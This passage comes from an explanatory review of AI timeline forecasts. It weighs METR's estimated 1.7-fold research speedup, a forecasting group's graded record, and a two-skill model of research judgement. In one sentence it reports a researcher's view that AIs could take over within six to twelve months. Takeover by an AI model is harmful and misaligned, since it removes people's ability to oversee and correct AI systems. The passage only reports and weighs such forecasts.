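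They made this change mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI is already speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November, so they kept only the simulated futures in which it happened. In those futures, the median date for the superhuman researcher is February 2027. The median is later if they also require the speedup to have been only 1.2-fold in May, and simpler methods that extend recent trends mostly give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

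Selecting futures in this way is reasonable if the 1.7 is right. But METR's estimate is very uncertain, and if it is wrong, the filter would select unusually fast futures for no good reason. The group's record is also mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. By November they thought AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario.

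Others have reached similar conclusions. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could potentially take over within six to twelve months, while the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Most of these forecasts respond to the same METR report, so they are not independent evidence.

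ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, shows how much depends on a single assumption. His model, based on the AI Futures Project's, divides a researcher's judgement into two skills. One is predicting whether a gain in a small experiment will carry over to a large one, which an AI can practise because the large experiment gives an answer. The other is knowing whether a higher score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to measure. The AI Futures Model has judgement improve by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If both skills improve at that rate, ronbodkin's version has AI surpassing top experts at nearly everything in June 2027. If the second improves by only half a standard deviation, the date becomes February 2029.

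The lower rate is a guess, but the models in Epoch AI's test showed this weakness when they mistook chance variation for success. If AIs could do most other research by mid-2027, the slower forecast would leave twenty more months in which they were fast but not yet better than the best people. At thirty times human speed, each copy would do fifty years of thinking in that time.
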